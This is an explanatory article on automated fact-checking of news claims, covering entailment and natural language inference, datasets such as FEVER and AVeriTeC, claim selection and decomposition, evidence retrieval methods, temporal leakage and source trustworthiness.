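# Automated fact-checking of news claims with retrieved evidence and entailment models

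## What automated claim verification is and what entailment means

Automated claim verification is the use of software to check factual claims against written evidence. A system takes a claim, such as a sentence from a politician's newsletter, looks for text that bears on it, and assigns a verdict, usually *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough evidence*. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have worked on the task since the mid-2010s. They usually treat the judging step as a question of entailment, which means whether the claim follows from the evidence. Many authors use "claim verification" and "automated fact-checking" interchangeably, but some distinguish them. In *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification*, Zerong, Li and colleagues (2025) reserve "claim verification" for systems that are given their evidence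 and "fact-checking" for systems that must first find it.

### The fact-checker's work and the pipeline

Some fact-checkers work for newspapers, magazines or publishing houses and check copy before publication. Others work for organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States or Full Fact in Britain and check what public figures have already said. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022) uses the example of Donald Trump's remark about manufacturing: "I brought back 700,000 jobs. Obama and Biden brought back nothing." To check it, a journalist has to find the job figures for both administrations, possibly in many places, decide how far to trust each source, and compare the numbers. PolitiFact rated the remark False. This kind of check takes a professional several hours or even days, and the journalist still has to explain the verdict, because the word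 "false" alone often fails to persuade readers.

Vlachos and Riedel (2014) proposed splitting fact-checking into steps that existing NLP methods could handle. In the pipeline that grew out of their proposal, the system picks out a claim worth checking, then searches an encyclopedia, a document collection or the open web for evidence, often narrowing documents down to a few sentences. It then compares the claim with the evidence, assigns a verdict and may produce a written justification. Most research has focused on predicting the verdict. Of the 156 papers on building or testing systems that Zerong and colleagues reviewed, 144 predict a verdict, 76 retrieve documents and 56 generate a justification. They set aside a further 56 papers on open-web fact-checking, so the retrieval count is on the low side.

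Automated systems largely leave out one part of the journalist's job, deciding how far to trust each source. According to Guo and colleagues, most systems assume that their source, such as Wikipedia or whatever a search engine returns, is trustworthy, and treat a claim as accurate if it agrees with that source. Since then, Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models*, have described a surge of systems that pair large language models with a search step, where earlier ones used classifiers trained for the purpose. These newer systems still depend on what the retrieved passages contain.

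### Textual entailment

A premise entails a hypothesis when a person who reads the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than logical entailment, which requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible situation where the premise is true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled *neutral*).

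Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described the first large NLI dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Given their sample caption, "Two dogs are running through a field," a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (labelled entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) or "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction, since the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once).

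Entailment runs in one direction. "Two dogs are in a field" entails "Animals are outdoors", but animals outdoors could be cows, so swapping the sentences changes the label to neutral. Fact-checking therefore treats the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Entailment then gives the verdict *supported*, contradiction gives *refuted*, and neutral gives *not enough evidence*. The last verdict does not distinguish irrelevant evidence from relevant evidence that does not settle the claim.

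Datasets differ in their conventions for deciding when a premise fails to entail a hypothesis. Bowman and colleagues give the example of the premise "a boat sank in the Pacific" and the hypothesis "a boat sank in the Atlantic", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they do not. They avoided this ambiguity by tying both sentences to one photograph. News claims and evidence have no such shared reference, so a system can easily compare a claim about one event with evidence about another.

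Background knowledge causes similar trouble. The caption writers could use what they knew about the world, but Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave stricter instructions to the annotators of *FEVER*, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia. They wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled as not enough information if the only evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

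The definition depends on what a typical reader would infer, so it matters how much readers agree. In the caption dataset, all five annotators chose the same label for 58 per cent of the pairs that went through a second round of checking, and they agreed least about the neutral label. Annotators also disagree about real claims. Two annotators working for Zerong and colleagues judged 50 health claims against sentences already selected as relevant, and they agreed on 38 (76 per cent). The claim that antibiotics speed up the healing of an infection was one source of difficulty, because the evidence reported that only 5 patients in 100 benefit, which can be read in two ways without obvious error.

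Even if every reader agreed on an entailment verdict, it would still concern only the texts supplied. A faultless entailment model will return *supported* for a claim that repeats a falsehood in the evidence, and comparing the texts won't reveal when accurate evidence omits the one fact that matters. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer the words *supported* and *refuted* to *true* and *false*, because in many cases the system has not assessed the evidence at all. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) give the same warning in *AVeriTeC* about their own dataset of real claims. They write that its labels "relate only to the evidence recovered by annotators", and they did not intend the data for "truth-telling", in which they include automated content moderation.

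### One claim about emissions

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators rewrote each investigation as a set of questions and answers, cited a web page for each answer, and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who had not seen the original article, then chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts differed again, the claim was removed from the dataset. AVeriTeC adds a fourth verdict to the usual three, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, which covers disagreement between sources and "technically true claims that mislead by excluding important context".

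Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) give one complete example in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The claim, made by Republican congressman Morgan Griffith, is "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". The evidence consists of three answers: US greenhouse gas emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007, they were 6,472.3 million tonnes in 2017, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4 per cent in 2018 after three years of decline. The annotated verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

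In NLI terms, the label is neutral if the premise is only the 2007 total or only the 2017 total, because one number cannot show a change. Together the two totals entail the claim, since emissions fell by about 12 per cent between those years. Griffith spoke of "previous years", and a rise in 2018 does not undo an earlier fall, so the third answer only resembles a refutation. It also mentions the years of decline, which supports his claim, and it covers only carbon dioxide, while the claim covers all greenhouse gases. A strict reader could therefore defend *supported*.

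The annotators' verdict makes more sense in the claim's original context. Griffith was arguing in a newsletter that the Green New Deal, a Democratic proposal for drastic cuts in emissions, was unnecessary because the country was already succeeding. The latest year matters a great deal to that argument. PolitiFact's reporter Warren Fiske (2019), in *Morgan Griffith's claim U.S. has cut greenhouse emissions is tenuous*, weighed the same figures, wrote that "you can argue this either way" and rated the claim Half True. None of the three NLI labels means that a speaker has left out something important, so a system needs more than entailment to reach this verdict.

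The item also shows that the verdict depends heavily on the choice of evidence. Without the third answer, the correct entailment verdict is clearly *supported*. If the starting year is 1990 instead of 2007, the evidence counts against the claim, because emissions in 2017 were slightly higher than in 1990. The claim's wording doesn't determine which starting year is correct.

The figure of 6,472.3 was not final. It appears in the February 2019 draft of *Trends in Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2019), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's annual inventory. The final version, issued that April, lowered the total for 2017 to 6,456.7. The revision is far too small to affect the verdict, but a model given the old number could not detect that a newer one existed. AVeriTeC's annotators may not have known about it either. Their item dates the claim to 2020, when the final figure had long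 been public, although Griffith's newsletter went out on 11 February 2019. The item's answer also gives the total in "carbon dioxide", omitting the word "equivalent". The agency uses carbon dioxide equivalent to put all the gases on one scale. An entailment model treats the evidence it receives as true, including errors like these.

### From entailment challenges to FEVER

Research on entailment began well before anyone applied it to news. From the mid-2000s, the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges gave teams sets of hand-labelled text pairs. The sets were generally of high quality, but each had fewer than a thousand examples, too few to train neural networks. In 2015, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a dataset based on captions, provided enough examples to train them, with 570,152 pairs from about 2,500 crowdworkers.

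Captions describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences. They rarely mention time, belief or obligation, but a claim about what a minister knew last year involves both time and belief. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) responded with MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten kinds of text, including government documents, magazine articles, telephone conversations and the report of the 9/11 Commission. MultiNLI proved much harder for models. One of the best model designs of the day labelled 86.7 per cent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, but only about 72 per cent of MultiNLI's after training on MultiNLI. Human annotators agreed with one another about equally well on both.

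Data for fact-checking was scarcer. Vlachos and Riedel had collected 106 claims from PolitiFact and similar sites. The pages included the journalists' reasons and sources, but not in a form that a program could use. A 2017 collection contained about 12,800 PolitiFact claims, but its classifier used only the wording of the claim and details about the speaker, without any evidence.

FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, combined claim verification with natural language inference (NLI) in 2018. An NLI system is given its premise, but a FEVER system must first find it in the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles before judging the claim against it. The first baseline system therefore ran a document search, a sentence selector and an entailment model in sequence.

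Thorne and colleagues built the dataset in two stages with 50 trained annotators. In the first stage, an annotator received a sentence from one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims from it, each containing a single piece of information. The annotator could also use the opening lines of pages linked from the sentence, so that the claims could go a little beyond it. The annotator then altered the claims in up to six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or swapping in a similar or a dissimilar person, thing or relation. Most annotators struggled to negate claims other than by inserting "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this.

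In the second stage, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim had come from labelled it *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough info*. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified the label. They were asked to judge whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim true or false, and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. The third label meant that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, so it also depended on the source.

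The result was 185,445 claims. Checking about one in six requires combining several sentences of evidence. For instance, to confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system needs both a page on the riots and one on Los Angeles County. Compared with what expert annotators marked with no time limit, the evidence marked in the dataset had a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 72 per cent, so nearly all of it was relevant, but more than a quarter of the usable sentences went unmarked.

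FEVER's three labels became the norm, and most of the datasets in the survey by Zerong and colleagues use them. Its claims have drawn more criticism than its labels. People wrote the claims for the dataset from encyclopedia sentences and made the false ones by altering true ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that the statements journalists check look quite different.

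## Picking out and splitting the claims to be checked

Speeches, articles and social media posts rarely consist of single-fact claims like those in FEVER. Before looking for evidence, a system has to divide the text into sentences, pick out the ones worth checking, and rewrite them to make sense on their own. It may then search for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, and may split a long claim into parts.

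Splitting a text into sentences is the easiest step, but even this loses information. Trump's remark about jobs has two sentences, and the second, "Obama and Biden brought back nothing", is no longer about jobs once a program separates it from the first. Neither sentence mentions manufacturing. Posts are harder to split because many people write them without full stops.

### Which sentences are worth checking

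Many sentences contain nothing that evidence could confirm or refute. Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking*, contrast "He voted against the first gulf war", a factual claim, with "I think it's time to talk about the future", an opinion. They also distinguish factual claims that are worth checking from those that are not. A fact-checker may want to look into a claim that the government invested more than 10 billion in education last year, but nobody will check a claim that a friend had coffee at breakfast.

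Two claims can both be statements of fact and differ only in how much they matter. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, define a claim's check-worthiness as whether people should spend effort checking it. A classifier that predicts check-worthiness is therefore partly predicting somebody's view of what is important.

ClaimBuster, which Zeng and colleagues call the first system to cover the whole pipeline, included this judgement in its labels. Its "claim spotter" sorted sentences into factual claims worth checking, unimportant factual claims and non-factual sentences. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model that learns a boundary between classes of examples. Its inputs were the words in a sentence, their parts of speech and the types of names among them. ClaimBuster then ranked the sentences so that fact-checkers could start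 at the top. A later system called CNC, for "claim/not claim", classified sentences only by whether they contained a claim, regardless of importance. Its developers tried above all not to miss any claims, because fact-checkers can discard a false alarm but never see a claim the software dropped.

Some research teams label training data for check-worthiness by writing a definition and having annotators apply it. Others use the claims that fact-checking organisations chose to investigate as positive examples. *MultiCW* (2026), a multilingual dataset, gets some of its positive examples this way. The second method takes little work and reflects real editorial decisions, but a sentence can end up among the negative examples simply because no fact-checker had time for it. Whoever supplies the labels also influences which speakers the software flags.

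CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, included a check-worthiness task in its first edition in 2018 and as late as 2024. In 2025, systems instead had to classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, a related task that Alam, Struß and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*. The organisers scored the systems by macro-F1, an average that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The best systems reached 0.85 in German, 0.81 in English and 0.69 in Arabic. In Greek, for which they had no training data, the best score was 0.51, while a program that labelled every sentence objective would have scored about 0.45.

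In 2026, the organisers' diagram of the pipeline still began with check-worthiness, but again they set no task on it. The three tasks were finding the scientific paper behind a post, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing complete fact-checking articles. Struß and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checkers still want help with selecting claims, so the change of tasks doesn't mean the problem is solved.

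### Making the claim stand alone

A selected sentence usually depends on the text around it, so it has to be rewritten to make sense on its own. NLP researchers call this decontextualisation. "He voted against the first gulf war" needs the person's name before it is useful as a search query, and "I brought back 700,000 jobs" needs to name Donald Trump and specify that the jobs were in manufacturing.

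Dates need the same care. AVeriTeC gives the wrong date for a claim in which Morgan Griffith refers to "previous years". A program that interpreted the phrase using that date would include emissions from 2019, which he could not have known when he made the claim.

If an article reports that a minister said crime had fallen, the claim to check could be that the minister said so or that crime fell. A news report of the speech is good evidence only for the first. Posts also refer to sources without naming them properly, as in "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", an example from Struß and colleagues, whose task is to find the paper a post refers to. Human fact-checkers look for the original study to judge its quality and to see whether the post reports it correctly.

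In the 2025 competition described in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025), systems had to turn whole posts into the short claims that fact-checkers had written about them. The dataset has 28,012 pairs of posts and claims in 20 languages. The fact-checkers' claims, which served as the model answers, are not always complete enough to check on their own. In one German post, the writer complains that "we" have the lowest average income, the lowest pensions and the stupidest voters. The fact-checker's version replaces "we" with Germany and drops the remark about voters, but it leaves out which countries Germany is being compared with, and the claim can't be settled without that. A French example reads, in translation, "Born during the landslide in Bafoussam", with no mention of who was born.

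Eighteen teams took part. The organisers used METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 that depends mainly on how many words a system's claim shares with the fact-checker's. The best result was 0.46 in English, 0.61 in Spanish and 0.13 in Korean, which had no training data. These scores are hard to interpret because METEOR can give a low score to a good paraphrase and a high one to a claim that has lost the word "not". One of the strongest systems looked for similar posts in the training data and reused the claims that fact-checkers had written for them. It came first in seven of the thirteen languages with training data.

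### Matching a claim to earlier fact-checks

People keep repeating the same claims, so if a fact-checker has already dealt with one, a system can return the existing article and skip the search for evidence. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) tested this step, known as claim matching, in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. Each system received a social media post and had to pick ten candidates from a database of claims that professionals had already checked. The organisers took the correct matches from links in the fact-checkers' articles and from the warnings that Facebook and Instagram attach to posts. The score, *success@10*, is the share of posts for which at least one correct claim was among the ten.

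When post and claim were in the same language, the best team averaged 0.96 across ten languages. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, reached 0.81 on English translations. When the languages could differ, the best team scored 0.86 and BM25 scored 0.60. Most of the good systems trained on true matches and near misses, then turned posts and claims into vectors and looked for the claims nearest each post. The third-place team on the same-language track translated everything into English, retrieved the 50 nearest claims and had a large language model reorder them.

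The average of 0.96 slightly overstates the systems' performance. It gives each language equal weight, but the best score was a perfect 1.0 in Thai, with a database of 583 claims, and 0.92 in English, with 145,287. Every post in the test also had a match in the database, so the results don't show whether a system would notice that a claim is new. On the other hand, Peng and colleagues know that their data lacks many valid matches, so some answers counted as failures were probably right.

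A match is also a looser relation than entailment. In one of their examples, a German post asserts that a statute of the occupying powers would lapse if turnout at an election fell below 50 per cent. The matching claim is "Germany is an occupied country", and a fact-check of that claim may not discuss turnout. Time matters too. If someone repeated Griffith's sentence word for word today, a fact-check from 2019 would not settle it.

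### Splitting a compound claim

New claims are then checked against evidence, and many contain several facts. Decomposition splits such a claim into smaller ones, or into questions that can also serve as search queries. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split a tweet into four parts. The tweet, from the day in March 2015 when a Germanwings airliner crashed in the Alps, reported that a Lufthansa Germanwings Airbus with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf.

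| Part of the claim | Evidence from news reports | Annotators' label |
|---|---|---|
| A Lufthansa Germanwings Airbus jet has crashed | A French minister reported no survivors from the crash of a Germanwings Airbus A320 | True |
| The jet was carrying 148 people | There were 144 passengers and six crew | False |
| The crash occurred in southern France | The plane crashed in a remote part of southern France | True |
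| The jet was en route from Barcelona to Duesseldorf | A German airliner flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit the Alps | True |

The simplest rule for recombining the parts is that a claim is supported if every part is supported, refuted if any part is refuted, and otherwise lacks enough evidence. The tweet is refuted under this rule because its count was two people too low, but its label in the dataset is True. Akhter and colleagues defend the label by arguing that the tweet probably came very early and that the other facts mattered more. In their own experiments, a language model reads all the parts and weighs them by importance, so the final verdict depends on a judgement of importance, as the selection of the claim did.

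Strict recombination also compounds errors. If a model classifies each part correctly nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four parts right only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). One wrongly refuted part is enough to reverse the verdict on a true claim.

The table also shows how parts lose their context. "The crash occurred in southern France" no longer identifies the crash, so a report of a different accident could support it. Adding the airline and date back to every part would fix that, but each part would then contain several facts again. A related problem arises when different documents each support one part but do not all describe the same event. Dey and Collomosse (2026) call this an aggregation error in *The Warrant Gap*.

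### Two tests of decomposition

Earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting a claim into parts improves verdicts. Akhter and colleagues suspected that this depended on which evidence the model is given with each part. They selected 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during five breaking news events and had GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 parts. Three doctoral students labelled each part using articles published within two days of the event, and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, classified each full claim as true or false.

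Without splitting, the model's macro-F1 was 0.564. The researchers then gave it the parts, following each one with either all the evidence for the full claim or only the sentences the students had marked for that part. They also varied whether they included a true, false or unverified label for each part, and where the label came from.

| Labels shown with the parts | All evidence repeated | Each part's own evidence |
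|---|---|---|
| Correct labels from the students | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| No labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |

The only clear gain, about six points, came when the model had both hand-picked evidence and the correct label for every part, neither of which a working system has. With the hand-picked evidence but no labels, the model did slightly worse than with no splitting at all. With its own predicted labels and the full evidence repeated, which is closest to ordinary use, it did much worse. The small improvement in the last row (0.596) is less than the variation between runs in that condition, and it still relied on evidence chosen by people.

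Akhter and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets, which had no labels or marked evidence for the parts. On 1,181 claims about many subjects, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, splitting made no significant difference.

They also argue, on weaker evidence, that a model which often answers "unverified" does less damage than one which gives definite answers and gets some parts wrong. A second, smaller model left 35 per cent of the parts unverified, against 16 per cent for Qwen3-14B, and caught only 4 per cent of the false parts, against 31 per cent for Qwen. Yet the final verdicts based on its labels were about as good as those based on Qwen's. This shows that accuracy on the parts is a poor guide to accuracy on the whole, but it doesn't show that abstaining is better.

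Dey and Collomosse tested different ways of splitting claims. They gave claims from four datasets to three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which had to decide whether the evidence supported each claim. Each claim in FEVER and in a collection of scientific claims came with one piece of evidence, while those in the other two datasets came with several retrieved documents. In the first method of splitting, a model sorted the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and judged each slot separately. Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop was on FEVER, where Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.7 to 61.1 per cent.

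Splitting claims lowers accuracy on FEVER largely because its claims are already short. "Shakira is Canadian" contains one fact, and neither the "who" nor the "what" can be judged alone. When Gemma checked the evidence against the full claim again before answering, its accuracy recovered to 78.7 per cent.

The 27.6-point figure therefore applies to rigid slots, not to decomposition in general. Dey and Collomosse also had the models split each claim into as many simple facts as it contained. This raised accuracy in six of the twelve combinations and lowered it in the other six, by at most 7.4 points. It also raised the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited text entailed the claim, as judged by a separate entailment model, in all twelve. For Llama 3.1 8B on one of the multi-document datasets, that share rose from 35 to 71 per cent. An editor who wants to inspect the reasons for a verdict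 may find this worth some lost accuracy, although no human experts checked the citations on that dataset.

Both studies suggest splitting only claims that contain several facts, and considering the full claim when judging each part. Both used models far smaller than today's strongest. A stronger model might split claims better, or might handle them whole and gain nothing from splitting.

### Statements that resist checking

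A prediction can't be checked against the outcome until the time it refers to, and many predictions don't give a time. A fact-checker can examine the figures behind a prediction, but if an article quotes an economist making the same forecast, an entailment model may classify the article as entailing the claim and return *supported*, even though nobody can know yet whether the forecast is right.

Opinions are easier to set aside, but Alam and colleagues point out that a subjective sentence can also contain a factual claim, which someone has to extract before checking it. The German complaint about stupid voters, for example, included a checkable statement about pensions, which a filter that removed subjective text would have lost.

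Insinuation is harder, because the writer never states the claim. One English post in the collection by Sundriyal and colleagues lists decades of research without a vaccine for HIV, cancer or the common cold, and ends "Less than a year for a Covid vaccine?" The reader is meant to conclude that the vaccine is unsafe. In the fact-checker's version, vaccines for those three diseases "should deter you" from having the Covid one. This is closer to advice than a factual claim, and it garbles the post, which said those vaccines do not exist. A system that checks only the literal sentences misses the message, but writing the message out attributes to the author a claim the author can deny making.

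None of the steps described here catches true facts arranged to mislead. Dey and Collomosse use the term "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim until the reader learns what it leaves out, and they do not expect their method to catch such cases. Splitting a claim like Griffith's doesn't help, because none of its parts is false.

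## Finding the evidence

Once a claim makes sense on its own, a system needs evidence to check it against. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that two language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence chosen by people than with evidence chosen by software.

### Keyword search

The simplest way to search is to look for documents that contain the words of the query. BM25, the formula that served as the baseline for matching claims to earlier fact-checks, is still in wide use. It scores a document d for a query q by adding up one amount for each query word t:

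BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is higher for words that appear in fewer documents, so "Griffith" counts for far more than "years". The constants k₁ and b control the effects of repetition and length, and Usmanova and colleagues use the standard values of 1.5 and 0.75.

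With these values, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes its IDF weight multiplied by 1. The multiplier is 1.43 for two occurrences and 2.17 for ten, and it can never exceed 2.5, so repeating a word adds little to a page's score. In a document twice the average length, the multiplier for a single occurrence is only 0.69, because a long document is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

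BM25 is fast, needs no training and works well for names and dates, but it misses synonyms. In one example from Usmanova and colleagues, a keyword search for the claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth missed the relevant sentence in the supporting scientific abstract, which used "suppresses". Another claim, "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", shared no words with its supporting abstract, and the search returned one about sea-surface temperature instead. BM25 also ignores word order, so it treats "Germany beat Brazil" and "Brazil beat Germany" as the same query.

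### Search by meaning

Dense retrieval can find evidence that uses synonyms for the claim's words. A neural network called an embedding model converts the claim and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, so the system retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the claim's.

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the system that won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. For each claim, the organisers supplied a "knowledge store", a fixed collection of web pages that stood in for the open web. The system cuts these pages into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and finds the 40 chunks nearest the claim. Many of them may repeat one another, so it keeps only ten, favouring chunks that are close to the claim and unlike those already kept. Closeness counts three times as much as variety. A language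 model then reads the ten chunks along with the text on either side of each, about 33 pages in all. Ullrich and Drchal think they won mainly because the model reads so much context.

Embeddings tend to blur exact details. A passage about American emissions in 2016 can have almost the same vector as one about 2017, even when the claim concerns only one of those years. Dense retrieval also works less well on text unlike its training data. When Usmanova and colleagues ran the winning system on scientific claims written by experts, its first five results included 73 per cent of the relevant documents, compared with 22 per cent for TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25. On AVeriTeC's claims, TF-IDF did better, with 13 per cent compared with 7 per cent. Both AVeriTeC figures are low partly because the scoring compares results with the evidence annotators chose, and other pages may serve just as well.

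### Re-ranking and hybrids

Many systems use a fast method to collect candidate sentences and a slower model to re-rank them. In the competition's baseline, BM25 handled up to 5,000 sentences per claim and passed at most 500 to a model that reads the claim and each sentence together. Reading them together makes it easier to detect that a sentence concerns the wrong year, but the model must run once for every pair, which would take too long for a whole collection.

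A re-ranker can only choose from the passages that the first step found. Factiverse, which sells fact-checking software, trained one on people's judgements of whether a passage was relevant to a claim. *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) reports that it kept 94 per cent of the relevant passages in a test, and that 27 per cent of the passages it kept were irrelevant.

Hybrid systems combine keyword search with embedding search. Some use BM25 to narrow the collection and embeddings to search what remains. Others run both searches and merge the two lists, often by reciprocal rank fusion, in which a document earns 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list. A document that comes fifth in both lists gets 0.031 points and beats one that comes first in one list and fiftieth in the other, which gets 0.025.

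According to Akhtar and colleagues, four of the seven teams in 2025 used hybrid retrieval and three used only embeddings. The top two teams used only embeddings, and the team that merged its result lists by rank fusion came last. This is weak evidence against hybrid retrieval, because the teams also used different language models and prompts.

All these methods look for text that resembles the claim or bears on its subject. They don't check whether the text is true, so a page that repeats a false claim word for word counts as an excellent match.

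### Searching with questions

Amatya and Setty found that using a claim as a search query often returns few or overly specific results. Searching for Griffith's sentence about reducing emissions is likely to return other politicians saying the same thing, while searching for "What were the total gross U.S. greenhouse gas emissions in 2007?" is more likely to return the government's figures. Factiverse therefore uses a language model to turn each claim into questions, which it sends to Google, Wikipedia and other sources.

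The AVeriTeC organisers tested how much the choice of query matters by counting how many of 20 claims had complete evidence that a web search could find.

| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 |
| Questions generated by a language model | 9 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 |
| The organisers' full set of queries | 19 |

Schlichtkrull and colleagues obtained the two middle results in 2023, and Akhtar and colleagues later added the other two. With so few claims, the difference between six and nine could be chance. The gap between nine and 16 is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that much of a fact-checker's skill is knowing what to ask. Newer language models may well write better questions than the 2023 models did.

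No working system could use the full set of queries, because it included the annotators' own questions and answers. It also included questions about the background and about whether the source was a satire site, which a model can write from the claim. The full set's result of 19 out of 20 shows that the evidence was on the web and that Google could find it, given very good queries.

Ullrich and Drchal's system won even though it searched with the claim alone. The organisers had already used the full set of queries to fill each knowledge store with about 1,000 web addresses, and had added the annotators' evidence, so most of the query writing was done in advance. Results look weaker on the live web. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists two systems that used the store and gave the correct verdict for 72 and 75 per cent of AVeriTeC's development claims. Two that searched the web scored 42 and 67 per cent,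 while GPT-4o with no evidence scored 53 per cent. The systems ran on different language models, so the store explains only part of the difference.

### Temporal leakage

A search today for a claim made in 2019 will probably find a fact-checker's article that gives the verdict. A system that copies the verdict looks accurate in a test, but there was no verdict to copy on the day the claim appeared. Researchers use the term "temporal leakage" when the evidence includes text published after the claim.

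Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, set two conditions for realistic evidence. It must be sufficient to refute the claim, and it must not come from an existing fact-check. None of the datasets they surveyed met both conditions, and models trained on one large dataset relied on text leaked from fact-checks. Amatya and Setty observed a similar effect in newer models. When they removed phrases such as "mostly true" from the evidence, the accuracy of large language models fell by four to six points.

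AVeriTeC guards against leakage by admitting only pages published before the claim. This works only if the claim's date is right. AVeriTeC dates Griffith's claim more than a year too late, so a filter set to that date would let in PolitiFact's article about it. Some developers also block fact-checking sites by name, which helps when a date is wrong or missing but does not exclude other sites that repeat the verdict.

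Language models can leak evidence too, because the fact-check may be in their training data. The most popular model in the 2025 competition, Qwen3, probably has training data up to March 2025, and the test claims date from 2024. To avoid this problem, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) collected 300 claims for *DEFAME* from fact-checks published after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Without a search, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62 per cent on AVeriTeC and 35 per cent on the new claims, where always answering "refuted" would have scored 43 per cent. DEFAME, which uses the same model with a search, scored about 70 per cent on both. The two sets differ in other ways, since nearly half of the new claims come with a picture, but such a large drop suggests that GPT-4o had been relying heavily on its training data.

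The new test also has a small leak. Where a claim had no date, Braun and colleagues used the date of the fact-check, so the search could return anything published while the fact-checkers were working.

### Claims that are ahead of the evidence

Date filters make tests fairer, but they also show how little a search can find in the first hours of a news story. Glockner and colleagues point out that misinformation tends to spread when reliable information is scarce. Someone may invent a story about an explosion before any reporter has reached the scene, when no page yet contradicts it.

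Journalists can create evidence by telephoning the ministry, asking a witness or consulting an expert, which a search engine can't do. Fact-checkers consulted experts on 30 per cent of the claims in AVeriTeC's 2025 test set. An expert's answer often first appears in the fact-check itself, which a leak-free test has to exclude. Glockner and colleagues conclude that under the usual definition of the task, systems can't refute most misinformation the way professionals do.

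Search helps once reporting has begun. Braun and colleagues tested a claim that the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, was dragged into a car after being shot, which happened in May 2024. GPT-4o had no record of the shooting and labelled the claim refuted, wrongly treating missing evidence as evidence against it. DEFAME found reports by CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera and labelled the claim supported. Before those reports appeared, the right verdict would have been *not enough evidence*, and a system that gives that verdict has to check again later.

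### Deciding which sources to trust

Most research systems do little to judge their sources. AVeriTeC's evidence stores contain many pages from Reddit as well as from the BBC and the US National Library of Medicine. Braun and colleagues rely on Google's quality checks and on using several sources, but acknowledge that search results may still be unreliable.

Factiverse's software drops sites on Wikipedia's list of fake news websites. It then moves reputable outlets up the ranking, using bias ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and trust scores from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Amatya and Setty do not report how much this changes the verdicts.

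Each of these signals has gaps. A block list works only against sites that somebody has already noticed. A bias rating describes an outlet's politics, not its accuracy. Trust scores usually come from surveys, so an accurate outlet can score poorly because many people distrust it. All of these signals rate whole outlets, so a careless article in a respected newspaper gets the newspaper's score, while a careful article on an unknown blog may be filtered out before it reaches the entailment model.

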